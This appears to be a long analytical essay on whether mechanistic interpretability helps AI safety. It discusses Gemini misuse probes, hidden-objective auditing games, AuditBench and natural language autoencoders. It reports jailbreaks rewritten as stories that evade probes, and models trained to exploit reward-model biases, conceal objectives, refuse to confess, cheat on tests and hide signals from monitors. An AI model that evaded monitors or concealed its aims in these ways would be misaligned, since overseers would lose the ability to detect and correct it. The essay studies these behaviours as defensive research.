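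This policy treats interpretability as a complement to other safety work. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had already given up hope of reading all of a model's thoughts. He argued in the interview that partial understanding would help if other techniques filled the gaps.

### From a research test to probes in Gemini

The linear probe's near-perfect score in March 2025 suggested that probes could monitor deployed models at low cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a second language model can double the cost of running a system, while a probe adds very little because it uses activations the first model has already computed.

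A simple linear probe trained for this task missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. It scored each word or piece of a word and averaged the scores, so a short harmful request inside a large body of computer code hardly affected the result. For example, if 100 harmful pieces score 10 each and 900,000 ordinary ones score −1 each, the average is still about −1, and the probe lets the prompt through.

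Taking the highest score instead would catch the attack, but a long prompt is also more likely to contain a harmless passage with a high score. One existing design of this kind wrongly flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues reduced this to 1.2% with a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten pieces and then uses the highest average. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

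| Detector | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed attacks rewritten by Gemini | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Improved probe | **3.0%** | **2.4%** | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker | 6.1% | 8.7% | **20.7%** | **2.04%** |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. By this measure, the improved probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also combined the two, sending a request to Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain. This made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. Neither method is secure against a determined attacker. When Gemini rewrote attacks as stories,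 the improved probe missed more than 40% of them.

Kramár and colleagues say that these findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. The project therefore produced a real safeguard, which the SAE research had not. It also shows that a good score on one proxy task may be a poor guide to performance on another. The linear probe in the March 2025 test recognised harmful requests to Gemma almost perfectly, but a probe of the same simple kind, trained separately to recognise cyberattack requests to Gemini, was nearly useless on long prompts.

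Whether SAE research displaced other safety work here depends on what one counts. Four of the paper's seven authors had signed the March 2025 post, and a fifth, Joshua Engels, had helped lead the study of 113 datasets. They could not use the time they spent on SAEs in 2024 to build monitors. This is one of the few cases where named people moved from trying to explain models to protecting them. It suggests that explanation research can delay other safety work, at least within a small team.

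But the earlier research on SAEs also contributed to the monitoring safeguard. The improved probe builds on the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of a text. Kramár and colleagues credit the simplest form of the attention probe to the same study by Kantamneni and colleagues that tested SAEs and found no general advantage.

It is harder to know whether Google needed interpretability researchers to build the probe. Linear probes date from 2016, and other researchers had already proposed probes for detecting misuse and handling long prompts. Engineers without a background in interpretability might have built something similar. The case that interpretability research helps other safety work would be stronger if Google had compared the two groups' work, or had shown that knowledge gained from SAEs improved the final probe.

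### The case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a fault in a program by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also argues that full understanding is more likely to apply to future systems, because developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

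Gao also disputes the idea that progress in ambitious research can't be measured. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the newer models were built to be easier to understand. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

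One reader replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a capable model contains more detail about the world than a person can take in. Even answering a single question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Another reader supported Gao by raising a problem specific to probes. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector, it may learn to hide the signal without changing the behaviour. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead.

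The DeepMind team accepts that ambitious research may succeed and should continue as one approach among several, but it thinks one more researcher would usually do more good on a practical task. It would also judge ambitious methods by what they make possible rather than by how closely they reproduce a model's activations. Gao's measures come closer to testing understanding than reconstruction error does, but they don't show that the understanding makes a system safer. On present evidence, the team's position is stronger for work that must produce useful results within a few years. Gao's position is more attractive if dangerous systems differ greatly from today's or arrive much later.

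A commenter on the team's December post raised a different objection, arguing that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. Researchers who must justify each project by its effects within ten years might never begin such work.

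The team had anticipated this and conceded that it might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to support. But they believe researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that most would benefit from checking after about two weeks whether an idea is leading anywhere. They accept continuing if there are signs of progress. The post also describes a team at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that has been unusually successful by exploring freely and using objective tasks mainly to check its conclusions at the end. The DeepMind team attributes this success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers do not have.

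Newton and Darwin are also a selective sample, since nobody remembers the undirected projects that failed. Comparing the two approaches properly would require counting the failures of both, which neither side has done.

### Whether baselines select against understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, criticises the comparison with simpler methods. Studying a model's internals takes substantial resources that baselines such as prompting don't require. The essay argues that the projects that survive will therefore be those that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. It questions whether a field can pursue both higher scores and understanding at once, and urges researchers to commit to one.

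The Gemini probes fit this description. They detect attacks, but they don't explain what makes a request harmful or how the model represents it. A research group rewarded only for such results would have little reason to study those questions.

In its December post, the team argues that a proxy task can measure understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to predict how a model will respond to a change in its activations. When the aim is understanding, the team considers a correct and surprising prediction more important than beating other methods. This standard would protect some basic research from the selection that the essay describes, if managers and reviewers reward such predictions.

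The evidence does not fully justify Google DeepMind's decision to cut back research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team considers SAEs most useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but the main tests behind the decision measured how well SAEs detect or produce concepts that researchers had already named. Kantamneni and colleagues examined one kind of discovery, finding errors and accidental patterns in datasets, and got similar results with simpler methods. Finding an unexpected aim or behaviour in a model is a different task. To test SAEs on it, researchers would have to hide an aim or behaviour in a model and see whether people with SAEs find it more often or sooner than people without them.

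## Audits with and without access to a model's internals

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a test of this kind. They had trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and they asked people who didn't know the objective to find it. The organisers of such an audit know the objective, so they can count how often auditors find it with different tools. These experiments come closer than any others to measuring what interpretability adds to behavioural evaluation. So far it seems to add little for auditors who have good behavioural tools, although an objective planted for a test may be a poor substitute for a real hidden objective.

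### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three of the teams found it. The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and its objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. To plant this objective, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide what it was doing. An auditor who noticed chocolate in odd recipes had found only a symptom of the model's exploiting what it had learned about reward models.

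The teams' success doesn't show which tools made the difference. Later versions of the audit use automated auditors, so researchers can repeat them as often as they like, which helps to separate the effect of SAEs from that of access to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such version by Bricken and colleagues (2025). Its auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with an SAE whose training data left out the invented documents. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents.

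Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), on general text only. An NLA is a pair of language models. The first describes in words a model's internal activity at one point in a text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. The NLAs in the study recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activity. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't require the description to be true, and NLAs sometimes invent details, such as a reference to a book that the text never mentions.

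Automated auditors with an NLA and an ordinary chat interface could find the objective without access to any training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not their shared aim of pleasing a reward model.

Access to the right data also worked well. Auditors who could search only the data from the first step often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no added advantage. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later training and mostly searched there, and the NLA did help them. For a company that holds its own training data, giving the auditor better advice about where to search might have helped as much as the NLA.

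This is the best result for interpretability in an auditing game, but the researchers gave the NLA an advantage by training it on the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model isn't enough to establish whether it works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 behaviours planted in it. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic, appear only in certain circumstances.

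The team planted each behaviour in four ways. It taught the behaviour through either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. It then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it could write up to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before naming ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of the ten was right. The team compared 13 sets of tools and tested each set 16 times on each audited model, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table gives the main results.

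| Tools added to ordinary chat | Reads or alters internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many prompts | No | **58.0%** |
| Writing the user's message, with many prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Average of four other tools | Yes | about 39% |

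The three best tools are behavioural. Text completion has the model continue a plain document instead of answering as an assistant, another tool has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. All three may get past training that taught the model what to hide when it speaks as an assistant. On their own they did no better than ordinary chat, but they worked when a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and gave the auditor all the results.

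The four tools in the last row include SAEs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity). On average, the four did slightly better than ordinary chat and far worse than the best behavioural tools. Their average is calculated from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for each group of models.

The results depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. On models trained with documents and imitation, the tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by more than three points. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles how they learned the behaviour. Its overall rate implies about 31% on the rest. On the hardest group, the KTO models trained on conversations,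 no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

SAEs clearly helped with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. The auditor noticed the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It did so in 8 runs with SAEs, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 runs each with text completion and prefilling with many prompts.

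### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools of this kind on behaviour that had arisen by itself. They searched for strange answers, mostly to prompts from real users, and edited the prompts to find out what had caused the answers. In 26 of 30 answers, for example, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. The names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

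An automated auditor then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Some auditors could also use, up to five times, a tool that reads Gemma's internal activity. The table gives each auditor's AUC on 1,294 such questions.

| What the auditor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | **0.819** | **0.793** | **0.814** |
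| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any auditor, and two tools made Gemini perform much worse. Varying the number of consultations didn't help, nor did having another model, Claude Fable 5, revise the prompts and settings overnight. The researchers found no gain on a second, smaller model either.

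The tools did affect the auditors' answers. With an NLA, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but in a sample of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, they stated the causal link between the two for only three.

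Some descriptions were misleading. Gemma once entered "xqc", the name of a well-known video streamer, in a request that mentioned no streamer. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so the auditor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. An auditor who saw only the conversation got this right.

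In a comment on the study's online summary, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers accepts the result as evidence against the tools but doesn't think it tests the strongest case for them, because anyone could have answered the study's questions by editing the prompt. Interpretability should help more where this is impractical, for instance when a model behaves well only because it has recognised a safety test, and nobody can write a test realistic enough to go unrecognised. This is a reasonable defence, but in such cases it is also hard to check whether the tool is right.

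Another defence is that these tools are more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had supplied the explanation. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. An auditor can therefore easily get many ideas about one strange answer by asking a language model. NLAs may still be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations for behaviour that nobody has noticed.

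### What one more detection costs

A manager deciding which audits to pay for needs to consider success rates and costs together. If an audit costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

c / p

In AuditBench, the auditor wrote 25,000 tokens per run, so each successful audit took about 43,000 tokens with text completion, 64,000 with a typical tool from the table's last row, and 70,000 with chat alone. With its 39% success rate, the typical tool would match text completion only if each run used a third fewer tokens.

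These figures leave out the cost of building and running the tools, which is considerable for an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. That would cost $1,440 at an assumed price of $2.50 per processor-hour. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1.90 in model fees on each behavioural investigation, not counting the cost of running the model under study. The main stage of training one NLA would therefore cost about as much as the model fees for 760 behavioural investigations.

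An NLA also takes a lot of computation to run, because it generates about 500 tokens for each position it describes. Describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens, 200 times as many as the AuditBench auditor generates in a run. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduce this computation by averaging the activity over many positions before describing it. Averaging made some information easier to find, such as signs that a model internally represented a fact as invented, but it made a single secret word harder to find.

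The company can spread the cost of training an NLA over many audits if the NLA works for several versions of a model. Training a new one for every modified copy would cost more than the audit, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The paper reports somewhat encouraging results from using old NLAs on copies trained to hide a word. The NLAs' descriptions revealed the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

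Average success rates are a good guide to which audit to run first, but a second audit should find what the first one missed, and a tool that does worse on average may be better at that. Petri, the automated tester in AuditBench, did worse than ordinary chat overall. But on models that defer to users who are wrong, the auditor succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's reports and 17 without them. On models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with the reports and 60 without. If runs were independent, two audits without the reports would find these behaviours 73% of the time on average, while one with the reports and one without would find them 85% of the time.

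A tool that reads internals could be worth buying for the same reason. To find out, researchers would have to give it to auditors who already have the best behavioural tool, and calculate

cost per added detection = added cost per audit / (success rate with both − success rate with the behavioural tool alone)

Suppose a company spreads the $1,440 over 100 audits, and the NLA raises the success rate from 58% to 63%. Each extra detection would then cost $288, plus the cost of running the NLA. The 63% is invented, because Sheshadri and colleagues added each tool to ordinary chat, not to the best behavioural tools. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the tools gave no improvement over reading the conversation alone, so they would not have been worth buying for that task at any price.

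### Planted secrets and real ones

Planted secrets may be easier to find with interpretability than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow subject tends to leave traces throughout its internal activity, so an auditor can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation. If concepts related to ships are active when someone asks for a recipe, the secret is probably ships. Gemma's mistake with the code had no such sign, since its cause was in the prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point formally. Under its definitions, a monitor that reads internals can outperform one that reads the conversation, but only on secrets that training put into the model and that are absent from the conversation.

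Some of the evidence from planted behaviour is positive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and natural language autoencoders scored well above a behavioural baseline. A simpler way of comparing internal activity, which needs no training, did better still on average.

Real hidden behaviours could also be easier to find than planted ones. Developers wouldn't normally train a commercial model to resist confessing, as AuditBench did, and a model that reasons in writing might reveal its plan. So researchers can't say which tools the artificial tests favour overall. They should at least vary how they plant the behaviour, since text completion would have looked far better in AuditBench if it had included only models trained on documents.

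AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because every model had a hidden behavior and the auditor could make ten guesses. False alarms are a real risk. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blinded audit by the UK AI Security Institute that included harmless decoys, in which a team classified only two of five models correctly even after a second phase. A company that investigates every false alarm would have to count that work as part of the effort per detection.

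The auditor's skill matters as much as the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that their AI auditor failed to use. When it audited a model that cheats on programming tests, SAEs revealed features about the format of programming competitions, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty often made models claim to have faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. A human expert might have done better in both cases.

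The auditor also used behavioural tools poorly. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and it succeeded far more often when a second model wrote the prompts. Researchers might therefore gain more from making existing tools easier to use, including those that read internals, than from inventing new ones. Results can also change with the choice of auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 reported very different rates of compliance with harmful requests for the same model.

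Some of the tools are not very good yet. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and that many apparent successes may come from paraphrasing the nearby text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training and made the oracles easier to use, but they describe the gain in capability as marginal.

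Even good tools may help less when the auditor is more capable. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judge facts about writers, such as their native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's own internal activity than when it read the writers' texts. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the texts alone. If auditors are at least as capable as the models they examine, reading the conversation may be enough for many purposes. The NLA would be more useful to someone who has to audit a model more capable than any auditor they trust.

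## The dispute over how much effort mechanistic interpretability deserves

Auditing experiments can only show what interpretability adds to tests of today's models. Many of its supporters care more about future models, for which nobody has results yet, so people debating how much money and staff the field deserves rely heavily on analogies and the field's record so far. Some researchers want to cut back mechanistic interpretability because they think other work would reach the same goals sooner. Others want much more of it before AI becomes more powerful, or would keep it as one imperfect safeguard among several. Neither critics nor supporters have offered much evidence about what other safety work it displaces.

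### Pursuing each goal directly

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, reviewed 20 ways Neel Nanda had suggested interpretability might make AI safer. Segerie asked whether other work would reach each goal more directly, and nearly always concluded that it would.

One goal of interpretability research is to predict what future systems will be able to do. Supporters often mention induction heads, parts of a language model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Models acquire this ability quite suddenly during training. But Segerie points out that researchers could detect the sudden improvement by measuring a model's errors and having it copy random sequences. Looking inside the model only showed them that induction heads appeared at the same time.

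Another goal is to detect deception. Segerie borrowed an eight-level scale of interpretability from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher. On that scale, only the top two levels would help against a deceptive model. In 2023 Segerie put the field at level two. He thought developers would do better to keep building models that reason in readable text and to monitor that text. For goals such as getting companies to cooperate, he recommended working on AI policy. He accepted that some people should study interpretability, but thought it could mean giving up hugely valuable other work, especially for researchers in large laboratories.

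Even if Segerie is right that every goal has a better method than interpretability, his conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three goals, and that a year of work on the direct method for any one of them adds 10 units of safety. If a year of interpretability adds only 4 units towards each goal, it still adds 12 in total, which makes it the best use of the year. If it adds 3 units towards each, the total is 9 and Segerie is right. He expected work that serves many goals to serve each one badly, and later granted that interpretability might help a bit with several. The disagreement is therefore about how much interpretability helps in total compared with direct methods, which nobody has estimated.

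About a year and a half after writing the post, Segerie reviewed its claims and graded how likely each was to be right.

| Claim in 2023 | Segerie's later estimate that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor guide to future systems | Over 90% |
| The field needs a more diverse range of projects | Over 90% |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI could reduce risk more with other work | Over 90% |
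| Interpretability can create a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| Whatever interpretability can do is probably easier without it | 30–70% |
| Auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Successful interpretability could do harm by making AI more capable | 10–30% |
| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% |

Segerie had become less sure of his main premise but was just as sure of his priorities. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had worked better than he expected, and simple probes had detected models with planted backdoors. Still, he couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. The nearest candidate came from a company called Sieve, which reported that SAEs gave it better control of a model on a coding task. The task's prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens, a length at which models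 tended to ignore written instructions.

Segerie argued that the large laboratories had better uses for their effort than interpretability research, because he thought their work on evaluating models and publishing safety policies had reduced risk much more. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI did both kinds of work, so his comparison may show which was more valuable without showing that either hindered the other.

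Segerie objected that interpretability can also make AI more capable, and that a model might learn to fool the tools. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in a comment on Segerie's post that both objections apply to any technique for building a model that behaves as intended. Segerie agreed that his concern extended beyond interpretability and said he considered most technical alignment work less important than governance. Moving researchers from interpretability to other technical safety work would therefore address only part of his criticism.

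### Complexity, compression and the record

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a large model has a huge number of weakly interacting parts, and that scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists, for instance, don't forecast the weather by following every molecule of air. They also doubt that a model's reasoning always consists of steps a person could follow, and compare it to the way drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next.

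They also argue that a leading model can't be compressed into a short explanation without losing detail. The numbers that make up such a model fill terabytes, while an explanation has to be short enough for a person to use. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same. A short explanation will therefore tend to leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

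This argument rules out explaining a model in a paragraph, but an explanation could be much longer. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, estimated in a comment on Segerie's post that a full explanation might be up to 1,000 times shorter than the model. He calculated that, at ten bits per word, explaining a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than three years to finish it. No one could keep all that in mind, but a company could have many people or AI systems search it for the answer to a particular question.

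Greenblatt himself was pessimistic for a more practical reason. He thought mechanistic work would need roughly this level of success to settle whether a model is deceptive, and that it was far from reaching it. When researchers replaced parts of a model with their explanations of those parts, the resulting model usually performed worse than a far smaller one, even though they had chosen parts that were easy to explain.

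Behavioural evaluation can miss unusual cases too, because a set of test questions covers only some of the inputs a model might receive. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project suggests that examining how a model works and testing its behaviour can miss different things, though that model was far simpler than a language model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue mainly from the field's record. From 2015, researchers produced images showing what individual neurons in image classifiers responded to. Some neurons seemed to stand for things such as whiskers, but many turned out to respond to several unrelated things. In 2020 a study found that one kind of heat map hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. In 2021 another found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one collection of sentences and a different one on another.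 In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task, and their account held up less well when they slightly changed the format of the question. The last example is SAEs, which were worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to get fewer resources.

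The failures on the list are real, but the list is selective. Heat maps are not a mechanistic method, so their failure is weak evidence against mechanistic research. The list also leaves out the probes that had caught backdoored models in 2024. Hendrycks and Hiscott might reply that probes belong to the kind of interpretability they support. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop this method, and he and Hiscott write that it has made models more honest and harder to attack.

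Representation engineering also has a mixed record by their own standard. In the Stanford comparison, steering worked much less well than asking the model in words, and in AuditBench, the auditor did worse with steering towards honesty than with ordinary chat. The probes in Gemini are a better result. If funders followed this advice, much of the money might move from tracing circuits to reading and altering representations, as effort at Google DeepMind already has, and testing might not gain any.

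### A race with capability

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei argues for much more investment in the field. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has one of the largest interpretability teams and would like to sell the results. He claims that many of the dangers of AI come from not understanding it. Developers can't rule out deception by questioning a model, because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. They can't block every jailbreak either, because they discover each one only by trying it. Amodei thinks a reliable way to look inside models, which he compares to an MRI scan, would help with both problems.

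He then argues that time may be short. He would "bet strongly" that such a scan will exist within five to ten years, but thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considers it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems while knowing nothing about how they work.

Amodei asks other AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability, and warns them that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it, for example with lenders, who may need to explain their decisions by law. He asks academics and neuroscientists to join in, since much of the work doesn't need enormous computing power. He wants governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He does not want a law that requires the tests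 themselves, because nobody yet knows what such a law should demand. He also wants limits on exports of advanced chips to China. If the limits gave democracies a lead of a year or two, democracies could use some of that time to wait for interpretability to improve.

On Amodei's own dates, it looks hard to have a working scan ready before very powerful AI is deployed. The earliest date for the scan is April 2030, five years from April 2025. If very powerful AI arrived in 2027 and governments used a full two-year lead to wait, they would still deploy it in 2029. For interpretability to help in time, more investment would have to bring the scan forward, or partial tools would have to be useful. Amodei relies partly on the usefulness of partial tools, saying that every advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker reason to put interpretability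 ahead of other methods that also help partially.

Mechanistic interpretability still had a long way to go. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Thirty million is about 3% of a billion, and naming a concept doesn't show what the model will do with it.

Amodei also set Anthropic a nearer goal, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He treats this as separate from the full scan. Anthropic does not seem to have published an assessment of its progress, and the public evidence from 2026 suggests the goal is still distant. In AuditBench, an auditor with a typical tool for reading a model's internals failed more than half the time, and in the study of behaviour that nobody had planted, such tools didn't help. Barez and colleagues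 wrote in November 2026 that the most detailed methods remain intractable for the largest models. Anthropic may have better tools that it hasn't published, but its interpretability team has since moved towards more immediate safety work.

### Judging research by its foreseeable uses

Segerie reasoned backwards from a desired result to the work that would produce it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that safety researchers do this too much, and should more often follow whatever gives them informative results about how the world works. Before anyone understood electricity, he wrote, nobody could have described its useful applications, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo considers interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thinks that is reason enough to pursue it.

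Segerie replied that people could use this argument to defend any research, and that the only way to choose between fields is to look at their particular difficulties and prospects. He is right that Ngo's examples can't settle how to divide a budget, because they are successes chosen afterwards, like the examples of Newton and Darwin in the dispute over Google DeepMind's policy. But a funder who supports only research with foreseeable uses will miss some valuable discoveries, so Ngo's argument justifies keeping some money for open-ended work. Ngo agreed, based on Segerie's numbers for new researchers' projects, that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

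Shah defended open-ended work by describing more specific ways it might help. For example, in a method called debate, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a judge. If interpretability could show what a debater was internally "thinking about", its opponent could challenge that too. Shah did not claim that this would certainly work better than ordinary cross-examination. He also wanted to try interpretability on practical tasks, partly because researchers would fail at them if they had misunderstood the model.

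Potts, a Stanford professor who studies language models, has answered several other doubts about interpretability, including whether it is possible at all. Potts argues that neural networks are closed systems that people designed, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't deterred from studying those. This is encouraging, but people designed only the training process, and biologists have had far longer to study their subject.

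Potts answers the claim that the field has led to no improvements with a list of them. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state-space models, an alternative to the usual language model design. Most of his examples concern performance, so they don't show that interpretability makes AI safer. Segerie had counted the discovery of induction heads as a possible harm because it might speed up AI development, but he later judged that interpretability had not made models significantly more capable.

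Potts concedes a lot to critics on safety, and even advises interpretability researchers to "diversify away from AI safety". In August 2025 Potts still had no safety success story to cite. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find or fix the problem. Google has since put probes into Gemini, which is a success story if probes count as interpretability.

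Dmitry Vaintrob makes a narrower defence in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. Vaintrob accepts that nobody is likely to understand a model neuron by neuron, but thinks this may not be necessary. An engineer can check whether a bridge is stable without modelling the crystals in its steel. If deception is also a large-scale behaviour, a tool might check for it at each word with little computation, without tracking every small detail. Vaintrob doesn't claim that this is more likely than not, and admits that it wouldn't make interpretability more important than testing or politics. Vaintrob's idea is close to the higher-level approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, so some defenders and critics of the field agree more than the titles of their pieces suggest.

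### One layer among several

In May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Nanda explained why he no longer believed that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. People who share Amodei's hopes argue that a deceptive AI can easily fake its answers but not its thoughts. Nanda replied that they demand more rigour from behavioural tests than from interpretability, which has equally serious problems.

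The most serious problem is that researchers can't prove a model isn't deceptive. They might find evidence of deception, but they learn little from finding none, because they don't know how much of the model they would have to understand to rule deception out. It might be 90% or 99.99%. Current tools miss things, and a very capable model might learn to hide its thoughts from them. Nanda expects that no method will be highly reliable against AI far more intelligent than people, unless AI systems themselves make research breakthroughs.

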